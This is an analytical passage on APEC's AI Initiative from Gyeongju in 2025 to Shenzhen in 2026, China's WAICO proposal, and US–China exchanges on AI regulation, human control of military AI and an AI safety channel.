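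In its briefing to the officials, PECC called "AI safety, governance and risk management" current priorities. In the corresponding passage of their published account, Luo and Miailhe instead wrote of "secure and reliable AI development" and risk management.

PECC also told the officials that participants differed significantly in their ability to detect an incident, judge its effects and respond. These differences are a good reason to offer training, but they do not show that the exercise trained anyone. To find out, PECC would have to test participants before and after, or bring them back for another scenario. It has offered to support recurring exercises, which would allow such a comparison.

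### Looking for results

The voluntary readiness reviews could give APEC a starting point for measuring progress, but the Chengdu forum's statement and Xinhua's and CADE's accounts of the ministerial meeting do not mention any member having completed one. Some members, including Chile and Indonesia, had already completed AI readiness assessments with UNESCO before the Gyeongju summit. They could repeat those assessments before 2030 to see what had changed, although a better score would not prove that APEC was responsible.

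The first annual progress report was also not yet due in October. Under the APEC text, it is due at the senior officials' concluding meeting of the year, normally held just before the leaders' summit in November. Even then, a member could report running many courses without showing that its civil servants used AI better afterwards.

Ministers expect to discuss implementation again in Vietnam in 2027. By then, some of the projects that won money in 2026 should be under way, and South Korea may have opened its Center. It would help if the Center published how many people finished its courses and how they were using the training a year later, since APEC's rules may not require it to publish anything.

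## What the summit did for the United States and China

Analysts also disagreed about whether the United States or China gained more from the Gyeongju summit. Trump flew home after meeting Xi in Busan and missed the leaders' meeting. Xi stayed, and in his closing remarks he proposed an international body to help govern AI. The AI Initiative does not include such a body.

China's premier, Li Qiang, had announced the plan for a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) earlier that year. Xi first commented on it at Gyeongju, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn (2025). He told the other leaders that the organization could set rules and make AI a "public good for the international community". Chinese officials suggested basing it in Shanghai.

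### Rival readings of Gyeongju

Tom Ramage of the Korea Economic Institute thought American withdrawal had given China an opportunity. Trump also skipped the G20 that year and attended only part of the G7 meeting in Canada. Ramage saw the WAICO proposal as a likely attempt to raise China's standing in the American president's absence, and expected further absences to give China more such opportunities. China was due to host in 2026, and Ramage wrote that the next summit might show "just how China-focused the APEC forum could become".

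Analysts at the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada also saw an opening for China but doubted that it had gained much. Sun Ryung Park, a researcher there, argued that Xi had used inconsistencies in American policy to pose as the defender of open trade. Park wrote that this message appealed to many members but also reminded them, especially American allies, of the risks of depending on Beijing. Most were still uneasy about China's subsidies, export bans and use of trade to exert pressure.

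APF Canada's *APEC Declaration Hints at a Changing Indo-Pacific* (2025) found that members "didn't appear to bite" on Xi's AI proposal, WAICO, although they were receptive to South Korea's. This is right about the outcome but may overstate the rebuff, because Xi raised WAICO in a speech and it is not clear that China ever asked APEC to endorse it.

Li Xing, a professor at the Guangdong Institute for International Strategies, gave Reuters an account closer to Ramage's. Li said China was taking advantage of Trump's absence to court countries worried about both American retreat and China's rise, and that Beijing would reassure countries like South Korea that it wanted "common enrichment" and not hegemony. Li works in China and was describing Beijing's intentions, so these comments are not evidence that anyone felt reassured.

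South Korea improved its relations with China that week. Xi made his first visit in 11 years, and the two governments agreed to a currency swap worth about $49 billion. In AI, however, South Korea moved closer to the United States, even though the US president did not attend the leaders' meeting. Ramage lists a technology agreement with Washington that covers AI, a $5 billion investment plan from Amazon's cloud business, and Nvidia's commitment to supply more than 250,000 AI chips. None of the Chinese–Korean agreements that Ramage and Park describe covers AI.

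Unlike the previous year's declaration, the one from Gyeongju did not mention the WTO or multilateralism. Heo Yoon, a trade professor at Sogang University in Seoul, told Reuters that members were acknowledging, at least to some degree, how hard it would be to restore the old trade order. Heo also thought they were wary of portraying the United States as a threat to free trade and China as the guardian of multilateralism, because few of them believed in a trade order without the United States.

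The declaration supports Heo's assessment of American influence. But in the ministers' separate statement, other members kept some of the language they wanted on the WTO, including a call to fully implement its agreement on customs procedures.

Other analysts thought both powers had used APEC mainly to deal with each other. Elizabeth Wishnick and Carita Reid, of the American research organisation CNA (2025), saw the Busan meeting as proof of the "enduring importance of bilateralism". They also quoted *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's journal, which called the handover of the hosting role the highlight of the APEC meeting. ISDP judged that Washington had won the more tangible concessions in Busan, including a pause in China's export controls on rare earths. ISDP also doubted that China could yet replace the United States as a provider of markets, norms and security.

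These assessments conflict less than they seem to, because Ramage and Li were mostly describing who attracted attention in Gyeongju, while Heo was describing what members signed. Attention might still have turned into influence over AI in 2026, when China had both its own organisation and the APEC chair.

### WAICO's founding members

China launched WAICO at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, with 29 founding members. It is an intergovernmental body outside the UN, although the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing ceremony.

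In an AI-generated summary of its report, Caixin Global (2026) names eight founders: Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil, Venezuela, Ethiopia and Cameroon. Two of these, Russia and Indonesia, belong to APEC. If China is one of the 29 founders, at least three are APEC members, since the other 20 are not named. Thailand, another APEC member, sent its prime minister to speak at the conference, but that does not show that it joined.

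This incomplete count gives APF Canada's analysts some support. None of the eight named founders is among APEC's richer members, and six are outside APEC. But Indonesia, a large economy, endorsed the AI Initiative and then joined WAICO, so members evidently do not have to choose between the two.

Xi also made more specific offers in Shanghai than APEC's leaders had made in Gyeongju. According to Caixin Global, China will provide 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years and share an AI weather-warning system with 30 countries. It also plans centres for applying AI with six regional groups, including the Association of Southeast Asian Nations and the African Union but not APEC. If China wants to lead on AI in the developing world, it seems to prefer doing so through organisations the United States has not joined.

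### The Shenzhen texts

Before APEC's leaders met in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November 2026, China also proposed that APEC itself issue a statement on AI. The statement would encourage the use of AI in health care, education and energy, call for "safe and trusted" development, and cover digital divides, according to EconoTimes' *China's APEC AI Proposal Puts Safety and Digital Access on Summit Agenda* (2026). Carlos Kuriyama, of APEC's policy support unit, said the American delegation was working with the others on shared wording, according to EconoTimes' *APEC Delegates Press for Summit Statement Amid U.S.-China Trade Strains* (2026).

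The leaders adopted their main text, the Shenzhen Outlook, at the end of the meeting (APEC, 2026). In it they endorsed a statement on using new technologies to support jobs and prosperity (APEC, 2026). The table compares both texts with the Gyeongju Initiative.

| | Gyeongju AI Initiative | Shenzhen Outlook, innovation section | Shenzhen employment statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual term | AI | Digital and emerging technologies | Digital and emerging technologies |
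| The AI Initiative | Sets it out | Commends it | Commends it |
| WAICO | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| AI safety | Not mentioned, but promises security and trustworthiness | Not mentioned, but supports "responsible approaches" | Not mentioned |
| Risks | Not mentioned | Data breaches, online scams and malicious misuse | Not mentioned |
| Who follows up | Digital and telecommunications groups | No group named | Human resources group |

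In both Shenzhen texts, the leaders used the term "AI" for the technology only when naming the Initiative. They also gave it only mild praise. The Outlook cites it as an example of APEC's efforts "to advance discussions", but does not mention what members had done in its first year or South Korea's planned centre.

Much of what China had proposed survived in some form. Leaders supported using the technologies in health care, education and energy, and encouraged members to bridge digital divides. The phrase "safe and trusted" was dropped, even though Chen Xu, China's chair of the senior officials, had told reporters two days earlier that members had reached an "important consensus" on AI, according to AsiaOne. The employment statement mentions safety only in the context of occupational safety.

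The term "AI" may be missing more because of Washington's vocabulary than because the subject changed. By then the Trump administration preferred to call AI "super intelligence". In September the White House said that Trump and Xi had agreed on that term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but Xi continued to say "AI" in Shenzhen. "Digital and emerging technologies" would have let the negotiators avoid choosing between the two terms. This is a guess, though phrases such as "digital and emerging technologies literacy" read as if someone had replaced "AI" throughout a draft. The forum that China hosted in July had used "AI" freely.

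Leaders went slightly further on risk than they had in Gyeongju by encouraging members to deal with scams, data breaches and deliberate misuse, all of which are harms that people cause with technology. The innovation section does not cover AI systems that fail or escape human control, although Xi discussed human control with Trump on the day the leaders adopted the text.

Ramage had asked whether APEC would become very China-focused on AI, and it did not. One reason may be that the American absence Ramage worried about did not continue. Trump went to Shenzhen and spoke at the leaders' meeting. China probably had more success with trade. Wishnick and Reid noted that Xi had called in Gyeongju for the digital transformation of cross-border trade, and a year later leaders welcomed a four-year framework for cooperation on it. Xi also offered $20 million for APEC cooperation and new institutions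 in fields such as digital technology and clean energy, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). That is more than all of APEC's project funds had available in the second round of 2026, though it is unclear how much would go to AI.

Heo's reading also holds up well. The Outlook's trade section does not mention the WTO, even with China as chair and presenting itself as the defender of multilateral trade. A host can choose the themes, but under APEC's consensus rule it still needs the United States to agree to the wording.

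### What Trump and Xi said about AI

Trump told the leaders in Shenzhen that superintelligence was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026), he then opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and said the United States would not allow anyone to stifle the technology. IANS, working from White House pool reports, reported that he opposed "robust" regulation instead. The difference matters because a government could reject international rules and still have strict ones at home. "Globalist" fits better with what the administration had said at the UN the year before.

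Xi asked APEC's members to use AI to upgrade their industries and to make it easier for data to cross borders. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xinhua's account of Xi's separate meeting with Trump, reports that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence.

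Trump and Xi were closer on AI than headlines suggested. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) fairly summarizes one remark from each, but Trump also acknowledged risks and asked for cooperation, and Xi spoke to the other APEC leaders mostly about growth. They disagreed more clearly about whether an international body should have any authority over AI.

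American accounts of the private meeting went further than the Chinese one. BigGo Finance, a news aggregator, reported in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) that the two leaders had agreed to establish minimum guardrails. Trump said they had discussed superintelligence with great interest but had not gone into its definition, which would make it hard to tell what the guardrails apply to.

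Treasury Secretary Bessent made the most specific claim the day after the summit. He told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Later in the interview, he said the agreement meant that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This second version is much weaker, because it would allow a general to order an attack and let AI choose every target.

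Neither government appears to have put the military agreement in writing. Xinhua's account includes only Xi's general statement about human control, and EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) noted that the Chinese foreign ministry described no specific safety mechanism. Biden and Xi's 2024 Lima agreement covered only nuclear weapons, but both governments announced it.

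The two countries took their most practical step on AI risk in Washington in September, when Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI safety. The plan was still vague by the time of the APEC summit. Bessent wanted either side to be able to warn the other quickly about serious incidents, but EconoTimes noted that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow a warning. The channel could still include the AI security hotline that a risk analyst thought possible in *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026).

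Competition continued alongside the talks. Three days before Trump and Xi met, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in overseas data centres. Bessent saw no conflict between the tighter rules and the military agreement, and argued that American labs' lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

Early assessments of the meeting were cautious. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, thought farm trade would be easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that both sides might start with it to build trust (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Analysts in *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), from the Singapore broadcaster CNA, expected the chip rules and an unfinished tariff deal to test the improvement in relations.

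The events of 2026 fit the view of APEC as a venue for bilateral talks, but they also suggest that Trump and Xi had little need for such a venue. Their meeting in Shenzhen was their third of the year, after Beijing in May and Washington in September, and they planned a fourth at the G20 summit in Miami in December.
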